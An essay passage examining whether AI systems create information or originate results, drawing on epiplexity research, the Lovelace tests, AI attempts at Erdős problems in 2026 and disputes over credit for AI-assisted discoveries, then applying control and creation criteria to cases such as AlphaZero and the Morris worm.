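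Learning may look like an exception, because a trained system makes predictions that go beyond its data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example that uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around after 18. A learner sees that an unknown function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and has to predict what it does to 0. The obvious rule leaves every number unchanged and gives 0, but the rule x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three observations and gives 9. For each of the 19 possible answers, equally many functions fit the data, so the learner's preference for the simpler rule must come from something other than these observations.

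Ebtekar and colleagues compare real learners with an ideal one that considers every possible program and favours shorter ones, given the information it already has. They prove that a learner can beat the ideal only to the extent that its code already contains additional information about the data, and "no algorithm can generate such information". They also stress that the length of a description depends on what the reader already has. Someone who knows *Hamlet* by heart can write it out from the title alone, while someone who has never come across the play needs the text or a way of finding it.

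### What a limited observer can learn

Neither Shannon entropy nor Kolmogorov complexity accounts for how long it takes to work something out. Finzi and colleagues think this is why both give such odd results for computers. They define information for a computationally bounded observer, who has limited computing time and so cannot extract everything the data imply.

This observer looks for the shortest description of the data in two parts. The first part is a program that assigns a probability to each possible dataset within a time limit T. The second part picks out the actual data, and the more probable the program made them, the fewer bits this takes. For data X, the observer chooses the program P that minimises

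|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E means the average over possible data. The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the data (short for "epistemic complexity"), and the average length of the second part is their *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can usefully learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random. If it takes 5,000 extra bits of program to describe a pattern, including the pattern is worthwhile only if it saves more than 5,000 bits in the second part.

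A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little time-bounded entropy or epiplexity. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every string the same probability, and longer programs do no better. Distinguishing the two quantities improves the creation clause, since the coin-tossing machine now counts as creating only noise.

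Some deterministic programs also create what looks like noise. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the sequence has a million. The Shannon entropy of the sequence is at most 128 bits, since only the seed is uncertain, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 128 bits plus the length of the generator. But if the generator is secure, no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can tell its output from coin tosses. For such an observer, Finzi and colleagues prove that n bits of output have a time-bounded entropy of more than

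n − 2 − nε

where ε measures how well the observer can tell the two apart, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If ε is one in a billion, the million bits have a time-bounded entropy of at least about 999,998 bits. A deterministic program has turned 128 bits into nearly a million, though the epiplexity stays close to constant because the observer finds no pattern to learn.

These figures are only an illustration, because the theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, and nobody has proved that secure generators exist. The figures also depend on the observer. Someone who could try all 2^128 seeds, about 3.4 × 10^38, would find the right one, and someone who already has the seed can print the whole sequence. As with the lost password, what the observer can do changes even though the sequence stays the same.

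### Patterns from an eight-entry table

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to see whether simple programs can create structure as well as noise. Each automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so a table with eight entries specifies a rule, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

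The researchers trained language models to predict what a given row of 64 cells would be 48 steps later. They ran each automaton for 1,000 steps before recording a starting row, so that the models would not be trained on its early behaviour. For each rule, they measured the information in a dataset of 100 million tokens, the units a language model reads and writes.

| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
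|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Rapid, then no more to learn | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Slow but continuing | Medium | High |

Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's previous value. An even number of reversals cancels out, so if the ends of the row join up, 48 steps move everything 48 places to the right. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the models' predictions were no better than guesses. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, which gave the models something to learn, though they could not predict everything.

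Given the starting row and the rule, the Shannon entropy of the final row is zero in all three cases, and the three programs are the same length. Epiplexity reflects a real difference between them that the older measures do not reflect, but it also means that a table with eight entries can create a lot of structural information.

Measuring this structure is harder than defining it, since nobody can search every possible program. Finzi and colleagues instead train neural networks and estimate how much information the training puts into them. Their quick method, which they admit is not rigorous, tracks the loss, or the average number of bits needed to encode each new item using the network. They plot the loss during training and measure the area between the curve and its final value. The area is small if the loss never falls, as with random data, or falls almost at once, as with very simple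 data. A slower method trains a student network on data from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to specify that data. The quick estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank datasets in a similar order.

The amount of structure can also fall when the observer gets more computing power. In another experiment with rule 54, some models predicted a row 64 steps ahead directly, while others wrote out every fourth row on the way. With little computing power, direct prediction worked better, and epiplexity rose as the models learned more patterns. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped. Finzi and colleagues think these models had probably learned to apply the rule itself, which has a much shorter description than a list of travelling patterns. They expect such drops to be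 uncommon with natural data.

An observer can get the same advantage by being told the rule. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to simulated financial crises. A risk model can learn a lot from a deterministic simulator if it sees only the simulated prices, but the epiplexity can collapse if the model also has the simulator's code. By this measure, a company could therefore reduce the information its simulator creates by publishing the source code.

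Finzi and colleagues also argue that a learner can acquire skills that the process that generated its data never used. They quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. A reader who predicts the murderer's name has to work it out from the clues, but the author may have chosen the murderer before adding the clues.

The researchers tested the idea with sequences of eight symbols in which the current symbol fixed the probabilities for the next one. The program that produced each sequence only looked up these probabilities in a table. The researchers then hid part of the table from the model. To predict as well as possible, the model had to use the visible part and estimate the rest from the sequence so far, and its final score matched the best possible score for doing both. Epiplexity was higher in these cases than when the researchers showed the whole table or hid all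 of it. The model had acquired a method of estimation that the data-producing program did not contain, although people had written the training procedure that led to it.

### Where AlphaZero's chess came from

AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, is a more impressive case than a row of cells. It learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its designers supplied the rules and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level of play, and the weights of its neural network contained megabytes of information.

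By Kolmogorov's measure, hardly any of that information is new. Running the same training program with the same random numbers would reproduce the weights, so the weights cannot be much more complex than the program and the numbers combined. If the random numbers came from a generator with a short seed, the whole description is short.

In one sense, a chess program that finds the best move creates no new information, because the rules of chess already determine the best moves in every position. Minimax can find them by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and assuming both sides always choose their best reply. A minimax program is short, but it would take far too long to run, since there are about 10^120 possible games by Shannon's 1950 estimate.

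A player with unlimited time would therefore have no use for AlphaZero's weights. For everyone else, they provide shortcuts, such as good judgments about openings and about what a piece is worth in a given position. Finzi and colleagues argue that for observers with limited computing power, a description of the algorithm differs from the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialised chips. On their account, the information came from computation, even though the rules had already implied it, because nobody had been able to use it before.

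This makes it hard to distinguish creating information from merely processing it. If AlphaZero only processed the rules of chess, processing was enough to produce better play than any human had managed. But whether the information counts as new still depends on the observer. Someone with enough compute to repeat the whole training run with the same seed could use the training program as a short description of the weights, and would find little structure in them that the program did not already provide.

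### Learning something from a deduction

Philosophers have a similar problem with logic. In the 1950s, Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed that the information in a statement consists of the possibilities it rules out. "It will rain all day" contains more information than "it will rain" because it rules out more kinds of weather. By this definition, the conclusion of a valid deduction adds no information, however long and difficult the proof, because the premises already rule out everything the conclusion rules out. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction. As *Semantic information and artificial intelligence* (2014) explains, it is a scandal mainly because people do obtain information by deduction.

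In *Two Puzzles About Computation*, Abramsky (2014) raises the same puzzle about computers. A program and its input logically imply the output, so what does anyone gain by running the program? An eminent physicist once asked him how he could speak of information increasing in a computation when, according to Shannon's theory, it cannot. Abramsky admits that his answer was not very convincing.

Hintikka's solution was to distinguish a statement's surface information, which is available before anyone has worked out everything it implies, from its depth information, which is available only afterward. Deduction can increase surface information without adding depth information. But on his account this happens only in some arguments about "all" and "some", and arguments that use just "and", "or" and "not" are uninformative. Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected in 2009 that these simpler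 arguments can be extremely hard too, and nobody has a fast method for checking all of them.

D'Agostino and Floridi explained the difficulty of an argument by the temporary assumptions it needs. Suppose someone is told that Ann or Bob has the key, that if Ann has it the door is open, and that if Bob has it the door is open. To conclude that the door is open, she may first assume that Ann has the key, then assume that Bob has it, and notice that the door is open either way. Neither assumption is part of what she was told. D'Agostino and Floridi called this virtual information, and they graded arguments by how many such assumptions a reasoner has to nest. A deduction can then be informative for someone who cannot handle that many nested assumptions.

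Other proposals try to explain what a deduction adds. *A quantitative approach to semantic informativity* (2014) measures information by changes to a database of facts. By this measure, the statement "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion" contains no information, because it is true whatever the facts are, but deducing the conclusion from the premises may still be informative. *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-theoretic Semantics* (2026) describes agents with different powers of inference. In one example, wise men who can see only some of their companions solve a puzzle with fixed powers of inference, without needing an unlimited ability to consider possible states of the world.

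Abramsky suggests that computation turns implicit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Someone who has the expression 4,871 × 6,093 already has a complete description of a number, but most people would have to calculate to write it as 29,679,003. He connects the puzzle with a principle in the logic of knowledge that anyone who knows something also knows everything that follows from it, which he calls patently untrue in practice. Turing had blamed much the same assumption for the belief that machines cannot surprise anyone.

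Abramsky does not regard the puzzle as solved. He thinks that calling a computation informative because it is difficult begs the question, since that does not explain what the inference does for the person who makes it. He also discusses the computer scientist Yorick Wilks's suggestion that what counts as a gain depends on the user. Turning 3 × 5 into 15 is useful to someone who wants the product, but someone who wants the factors of 15 needs the reverse step. Abramsky leaves open whether anyone can find a measure of information gain that does not depend on an observer.

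The calculator is also a problem for the creation clause. A perfect reasoner who had a deterministic system's program and input would learn nothing from its output, so by that standard no such system would create information. But an ordinary person would learn the product of two four-digit numbers from a pocket calculator, so by that standard the calculator would create information every time someone used it. Floridi also requires semantic information to be true, which would rule out a court case that a chatbot had invented, however new, but not the calculator's correct answer.

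### Structure as a matter of degree

A defender's best option is probably to count only structure that a limited observer could still learn after receiving everything that went into the system. Otherwise, a photocopier would create a great deal of information by copying an encyclopedia, and someone might do the same by rearranging a file. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, putting the final position either after the moves or before them. The records with the position first had higher epiplexity, and models trained on them were better at judging who was winning in other positions. But an observer who already had the records in one order could easily produce the other, so rearranging them should create almost no new structure for that observer.

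This requirement classifies several cases correctly. The coin-tossing machine and rule 15 both fail, and so does a pocket calculator if the observer has time to multiply. AlphaZero presumably passes for observers who could not repeat its training. However, rule 54 also passes, because the researchers' models still had plenty to learn after being given the starting row.

The defender could set a minimum amount of structure that is too high for rule 54 on a row of 64 cells. But a simple program may be able to reach any such minimum if it has enough space. Finzi and colleagues expect the number of patterns worth learning in the Game of Life, a similar automaton on a two-dimensional grid, to grow with the size of the grid, but they have not proved this. Assuming that certain secure cryptographic functions exist, they prove only that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion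 to the logarithm of the data's length, which is about 20 for a million bits. The evidence for much larger amounts is experimental.

The defender could instead set no minimum, accept that rule 54 creates some information, and say that more capable systems create much more. This is reasonable because it puts people and machines on the same scale and explains how someone can discover something just by working out consequences. The scale also gives sensible results for some natural data. When Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images, the text had the most structure and the images the least. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as the exact values of individual pixels.

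But someone who takes this position can no longer say that strong AI creates information while ordinary algorithms only process it, because rule 54 and AlphaZero both create structure by processing. A high score also isn't a sign of thought, since milk mixing into coffee can produce intricate patterns that a limited observer could study for a long time. Finzi and colleagues also warn that the measure ignores what the structure is about, so a model may learn a great deal from a dataset without any of it being useful for a particular task.

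To apply the scale, an inspector would have to state the observer's computing power and prior knowledge, and how she estimated the structure. Another inspector who made the same choices should get a similar figure. But the figure could fall if one of them bought a faster computer or the developer published the system's code, even though the system's output had not changed.

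## Judging whether a system originated a result

A system originates a result when the result is new and the credit properly belongs to the system, not to its sources or its users. Measuring the structure in an output is not enough to establish who deserves the credit. If a chatbot prints a proof that a mathematician published in 1970, the proof has plenty of structure, but the chatbot didn't come up with it.

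### New to whom

The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished two ways for an idea to be new, as Xie (2025) explains in *Human Creativity and AI*. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A schoolgirl who works out for herself that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is creative only in the psychological sense.

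The creation clause could require either historical or psychological creativity. If it requires historical creativity, most people do not meet it on most days. If psychological creativity is enough, a program that rediscovers a known theorem passes, provided it did not already have the theorem, which can be hard to establish. Newton and Leibniz both claimed to have invented calculus, and their supporters argued for years about whether Leibniz had taken the idea from Newton's papers. For a language model, an inspector would have to consider all the text its developers trained it on, which they rarely publish.

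Historical novelty alone is easy to achieve, since a million coin tosses almost certainly form a sequence nobody has produced before. The standard definition of creativity therefore requires an idea to be useful as well as new. Xie's example of something new but not useful is an innovative chair that is no good for sitting on.

Boden also described three ways of reaching a new idea. Combining means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as John Donne did when he compared a flea to a marriage bed. Exploring means searching the possibilities that a set of rules allows, as chess players do when they look for a new opening. Transforming means changing the rules to allow ideas that were impossible before. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found geometries in which the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180 degrees.

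Most scientists and artists spend their careers combining and exploring. A defender of the definition could say that only transforming creates anything, and that machines do not transform. AlphaZero, for instance, explored chess but could not change its rules. That standard would also exclude most of what scientists and artists do. Whether something counts as a transformation also depends on how an observer describes the rules. Giving up Euclid's parallel postulate transforms Euclidean geometry, but the same step can be described as exploring the range of consistent sets of axioms.

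### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), complained that Turing's test had encouraged programmers to trick the judges. They proposed a test based on Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. An artificial agent passes if:

- it produces an output
- the output comes from processes the agent could repeat, not from a fluke such as a hardware fault
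- the agent's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced the output

Whether a system's designer can explain its output is a better test of originality than whether the output surprises people. Turing's small program on the Manchester computer baffled anyone who saw only its replies, but it fails this test because Turing could have explained every one of them.

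Trained networks may pass the Lovelace Test too easily. The engineers who built a spam filter can explain how they trained it, but often cannot explain why it blocked a particular message, except by repeating the whole calculation. An ordinary spam filter passes the test if that counts as being unable to explain the output.

If repeating the calculation counts as an explanation, no digital system can pass. Engineers can save a system's program, weights, inputs and random numbers, then replay every step that led to the output. The requirement that the agent be able to repeat its processes makes this replay easier. Mark Riedl's *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) discusses the criticism that the original test is unbeatable because anyone with the resources to build a system could explain its output given enough time.

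A compromise would be to require an explanation that a person could follow, such as "it tried small cases, noticed a pattern and proved that the pattern continues". But then a system could stop counting as original when researchers learned to interpret its network, even though the system had not changed. The test would also penalise systems that write out their reasoning before answering, as language models often do, because this may give their designers a good idea of how they found a proof. Keeping a clear notebook does not reduce the credit a mathematician deserves for her proof.

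Riedl's version drops the requirement about explanation. A human judge chooses a type of work, such as a story, and a set of constraints that people can express in ordinary language. The agent passes if its work satisfies the judge and a referee agrees that the challenge was realistic for an average person. For example, a judge might ask for a ghost story in which nobody speaks, set in a dentist's waiting room.

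Riedl's test does not explicitly require the work to be new, but the constraints make copying difficult. Suppose one existing story in ten satisfies any given constraint, and the constraints are independent. Then only one story in a million would satisfy six of them. The agent would have to be lucky to find a suitable story to copy, though it could still borrow most of an existing story and change the details.

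The test also gives a score, which is the average number of challenges the agent passes when each judge sets challenges until it fails one. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) gives the formula as Σnᵢ/|H|, where nᵢ is the number of the first challenge from judge i that the agent fails and |H| is the number of judges. If the agent fails the fourth challenge from one judge and the sixth from another, the formula gives 5, but the agent passed 3 and 5 challenges, an average of 4. The formula gives the correct average if the challenges are numbered from zero.

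### What judges can tell from the output

Riedl's test relies on human judges, and recent experiments suggest that people often cannot tell whether a person or an AI made a work. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, showed human paintings and images from the AI system DALL-E 2 to 46 people in Poland with a background in cognitive or computer science. They picked the AI image from each of five pairs and judged three more images individually. Under some conditions they did no better than chance, and they rated the AI art about as highly as the human art.

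Gajewska concludes that AI systems can meet the criteria of creative intelligence, but her materials show why more information is needed. In one pair, participants had to choose between Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* and DALL-E 2's transformation of it. Someone who mistook the transformation for a human work would have been partly right, since much of it came from Klimt. OpenAI had also posted the DALL-E 2 images online, so people had probably discarded worse attempts.

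In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared 100 stories people had posted on an internet forum with 100 stories by five language models. Human readers rated them on 11 qualities without knowing who or what had written them. The average creativity rating was 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.569). The AI stories scored significantly higher only for authenticity and elaboration (amount of detail).

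A language model that rated the same stories gave every AI story a perfect score for originality and a perfect 5 for creativity. The human stories averaged 4.90 for creativity. The model's ratings of how surprising the human stories were barely correlated with the human readers' ratings. Tutone and colleagues used only one model as a judge, so others might do better, but an inspector shouldn't assume that an AI judge will be impartial.

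They also calculated a Creativity Index for each story, which measures how much of the wording does not appear in a huge collection of web text. The index had a correlation of only 0.07 with the human creativity ratings, so the ratings were almost useless for telling how much of a story's wording was already online.

Judging originality is also difficult because the same system can produce very different results each time. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, gave 14 models two standard creativity tests. In one, which asks for unusual uses for everyday objects, every model's average score was higher than the human average. But only 0.28% of the models' responses reached the level of the top 10% of human responses. A single model given the same prompt repeatedly could produce answers ranging from below average to original.

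At a rate of 0.28%, someone would need about 250 independent responses for an even chance of getting at least one at that level. If she then showed people only the best one, they would get a misleading impression of the model and would not see her contribution. The models in this experiment date from early 2025 or before, so the rate is probably out of date, but the problem of selection remains.

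### Four questions about a result's history

Instead of relying on the output alone, an inspector can investigate how a result came about. She should ask:

1. Was the result already in the sources?
2. Who chose the problem?
3. Who selected among the attempts?
4. Who verified the outcome?

A system's sources include its training data, any documents it could search and everything its users told it. If the exact result appears in these sources, the system did not originate it, but a similar result does not rule out origination, because people also build on earlier work. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, discusses a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao describes a range of cases, from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques in a way that amounts to legitimate research.

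Whoever chose the problem deserves credit for the question, and sometimes for part of the answer. For example, someone who asks whether 2^67 − 1 is prime leaves all the work to the system, but someone who asks whether it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 has already done the hard part by finding the factors, and the system only has to multiply them.

Choosing one of a system's N attempts provides at most log₂ N bits of information, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 attempts. The chooser's share of the credit depends on how much information the result contains. If a program prints 1,000 random guesses at a 10-bit password and a person recognises the right one, nearly all the credit belongs to the person. If a system writes 1,000 different 20-page proofs and a person finds the correct one, her 10 bits are a small part of the result, even if finding it took her months.

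Whoever produces a result keeps the credit for it when someone else verifies it. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet should be. He still gets credit for that prediction, although Johann Galle confirmed it by finding Neptune close to that position. Without verification, though, nobody knows whether there is a discovery to credit. A system that cannot tell its correct answers from its mistakes also leaves an important part of research to others.

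These questions can lead to more than one verdict about the same result. An inspector might conclude that a system originated a proof but not the conjecture it proves, or that it found a useful idea in someone else's paper.

### Two claims about Erdős problems

Mathematics suits this procedure because people can often establish beyond reasonable doubt whether a result is correct. Many of the best-known AI results concern problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website listing 1,217 of these problems.

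In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that the company's GPT-5 model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", because "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had helpfully found published solutions that he had missed, but it had not originated them.

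The research organisation Epoch AI ran a much better test, which it described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026). Bloom chose 68 open problems that he considered important and difficult. A system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a proof assistant, without human guidance or internet access. It had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's successful attempts cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. It also solved Problem 1 in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this because it cost $405, which was over the limit. Astra was able to exceed the limit because the testers had estimated its costs from an older model's prices, which were about half of Astra's.

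Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest member of such a set with n members must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that it need not be, because for any fraction, however small, some such set has a largest member below that fraction of 2^n. The proof does not show how large the set has to be.

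Astra solved two more problems in further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, bringing the total to 5 of 68. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Epoch AI also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none.

Astra probably originated these proofs, judging by the four questions. Bloom chose the problems, but nobody chose among Astra's attempts in the main test, and Lean checked the proofs. The solutions were also unlikely to be in Astra's training data already. Bloom's website had wrongly listed some solved problems as open in 2025, but mathematicians had studied most of these 68 extensively for decades and would probably have noticed a published solution.

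The originality of the solutions is harder to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small, overlooked change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem. They expected a solution to any of the 68 problems to contain important new ideas, but were not certain. Repeating the test gives some information about this. Astra solved Problem 74 in all six attempts, using what seemed to be three distinct arguments, while its two solutions to Problem 1 seemed essentially the same.

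Other AI results have owed more to earlier work than their developers first claimed. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least ten years, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The system may still have originated the final steps, but OpenAI had overstated how much the system did without relying on earlier work.

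### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The manuscripts included solutions to many of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October.

*OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times, reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant enough. Dividing the 372 groups by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is not a reliable success rate because OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results and a group may cover more than one problem. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland argues that OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Tao had already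 complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures.

Most results followed one fixed procedure and used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Exceptions included a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up a person edited for readability. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so outsiders cannot check whether they contained useful hints.

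Verification is still incomplete. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published in late November, reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors that may be serious.

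A correct result may lack a Lean proof because formalising an argument can take far more work than writing it. An earlier OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a result that the 18-page version could cite.

A correct proof may be of little use if nobody can follow it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. An unreadable proof can still be original, but it is hard to tell whether its ideas are new until someone understands them.

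### When people dispute the credit

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whose ideas it uses. In September 2026 OpenAI published a claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on it, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. An inspector could settle the dispute only by seeing what information the model had received, not by formalising the proof again.

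A dispute in biology that month is harder still. Anthropic said that its Claude model had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. But a research group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

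Both accounts could be true, since "helped discover" does not mean "discovered alone". If the researchers had already reached the conclusion and Claude repeated it, they deserve the credit. If Claude noticed that their data supported a conclusion they had missed, it may have originated that conclusion, though they still deserve credit for the data. Claude may also have reached the result without using what they had told it.

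Searching the published literature would not distinguish these possibilities if some of the group's findings were unpublished. To compare Claude's output with the information it had received, an inspector would need dated notes showing what the group knew before it consulted Claude, complete records of the relevant conversations, and information about whether any of the findings had entered Claude's training data.

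Such records might not settle how much Claude contributed. Suppose the notes listed three possible explanations and Claude picked the right one. It made a real contribution if it gave a good reason that the researchers had overlooked, but contributed very little if it guessed. The inspector would have to examine Claude's reasons, and an expert might reasonably disagree with her about how much they added.

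It may also be impossible to divide the credit by asking what would have happened without Claude or without the researchers, since perhaps neither would have reached the conclusion alone. Human collaborators often have the same difficulty, which is one reason scientific papers have several authors. From the public evidence, an inspector could not say that Claude originated the discovery, but could not rule out that it originated part of it.

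### Problems that people formulate

A common objection is that machines only solve problems that people formulate, so the real creativity is human. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says he mainly looks for the simplest cases that mathematicians do not yet understand, and that solving problems is secondary.

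People get credit for answering questions they did not ask, though finding a good question can also be a great achievement, and Erdős was famous for it. In 1939 George Dantzig, then a graduate student, arrived late for a statistics class and copied two problems from the blackboard, thinking his professor had assigned them as homework. They were open problems, and he solved them. The solutions were his, even though somebody else had formulated the problems.

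More recently, the mathematician van Doorn made progress on a problem Erdős posed in 1981. Quanta Magazine reports that he worked without AI partly because he wanted his projects to be "mine". He evidently thought a project could be his even though Erdős had asked the question.

A defender could reply that Dantzig could formulate his own problems, while a machine can only work on the problems it is assigned. That would be a real difference, but it concerns self-direction or some other ability, not who originated the solution. Dantzig would still have solved the two problems on the blackboard even if he had never asked an interesting question himself.

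The claim that machines never formulate problems is also doubtful. To write a long proof, an author usually has to find intermediate statements, or lemmas, that are worth proving. Litt says that in his own work, finding the crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Astra had to do something like this for Problem 74, which concerns networks that become two-colourable when a few links are removed, meaning that each point can be given one of two colours so that no link joins points of the same colour. In its proof, Astra removes links in stages until two colours are enough, then restores them in stages, using a third colour and carefully controlling where it appears. These stages were not in Erdős's question, and no person suggested them to Astra during the test.

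Several mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that OpenAI's unreleased model had itself posed some of the questions in the October release. They said these questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

If they are right, the objection fails for those problems, but posing a good question is harder than posing just any question. A simple program can generate endless questions by asking whether the millionth digit of π is even, then the next digit, and so on. An inspector would have to check whether the model's questions interested mathematicians, and whether the model or a person had picked them out from thousands of dull ones. OpenAI may have told the model to look for open questions, but that alone would not earn OpenAI the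 credit for them, just as a supervisor who tells a student to find her own research topic does not usually get the credit for the topic.

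## Applying both tests to the same cases

The table below applies both clauses to eight cases whose status is mostly clear already, to show how the clauses work together. The random number generator is a chip that turns electrical noise into bits. The Morris worm is a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. The mutating program copies itself with occasional errors, so its descendants differ from it. The self-play system is AlphaZero, and the AI prover is GPT-6 Astra working under Epoch AI's supervision. The prisoner does mathematics in his cell, and the corporation is a company with a research laboratory.

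The first three columns after the name are readings of the control clause, and the last three are readings of the creation clause. "Yes" means the case passes.

| Case | Nobody wrote its rules | Nobody can foresee its behaviour in detail | Nobody can stop it | Its output is random | It creates learnable structure | It originates results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No | No |
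| Random number generator | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Morris worm | No | Yes | For a time | Hardly | No | No |
| Mutating program | Partly | Yes | If someone releases it | Partly | Yes | Arguably |
| Self-play system | Mostly | Yes | No | If it draws random numbers | Yes | Probably |
| AI prover | Mostly | Yes | No | If it draws random numbers | Yes | Probably |
| Prisoner | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
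| Corporation | Partly | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes | Disputed |

The table leaves out the definition of control as a program fixing the behaviour, because all six machines fail under it. It also leaves out steering, which depends on what state someone wants the system to be in.

Only the thermostat gets the same answer in every column. The worm is never strong AI either, because it creates almost no new information on any reading. The other results depend on which readings the inspector chooses. The random number generator is strong AI if control means foresight and random output counts as new information. AlphaZero is strong AI if control means writing the rules and learnable structure counts as new information, but it is an ordinary algorithm if control means being able to stop it.

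The corporation is a poor test of the definition. People wrote its charter but not its habits, so it is unclear whether it is free from programmed control, and the credit for a new drug might belong to the company or to its chemists. People also disagree about whether a corporation thinks at all, so a verdict either way would not count for or against the definition.

The inference that a governable system does not think for itself relies on the column about stopping, where the definition gives its worst results. Only the worm and the mutating program can pass in that column. The prisoner, the only uncontested thinker in the table, fails.

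### The worm and its mutating relative

According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the graduate student Robert Morris wrote the worm to show how weak network security was. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy and skipped those that reported one. Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by faking that report, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received one. The worm checked computers far more often than Morris expected, and copies piled up until computers crashed. He and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the clogged network delayed their message until it was too late.

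Shutting down a computer killed the worm on it, but people could not stop the worm everywhere at once. Morris lost control of it because of a wrong estimate in a rule he had written, which has nothing to do with thinking. But the worm is not a counterexample to the whole definition, because each copy only did what the previous one had done and so created no new information.

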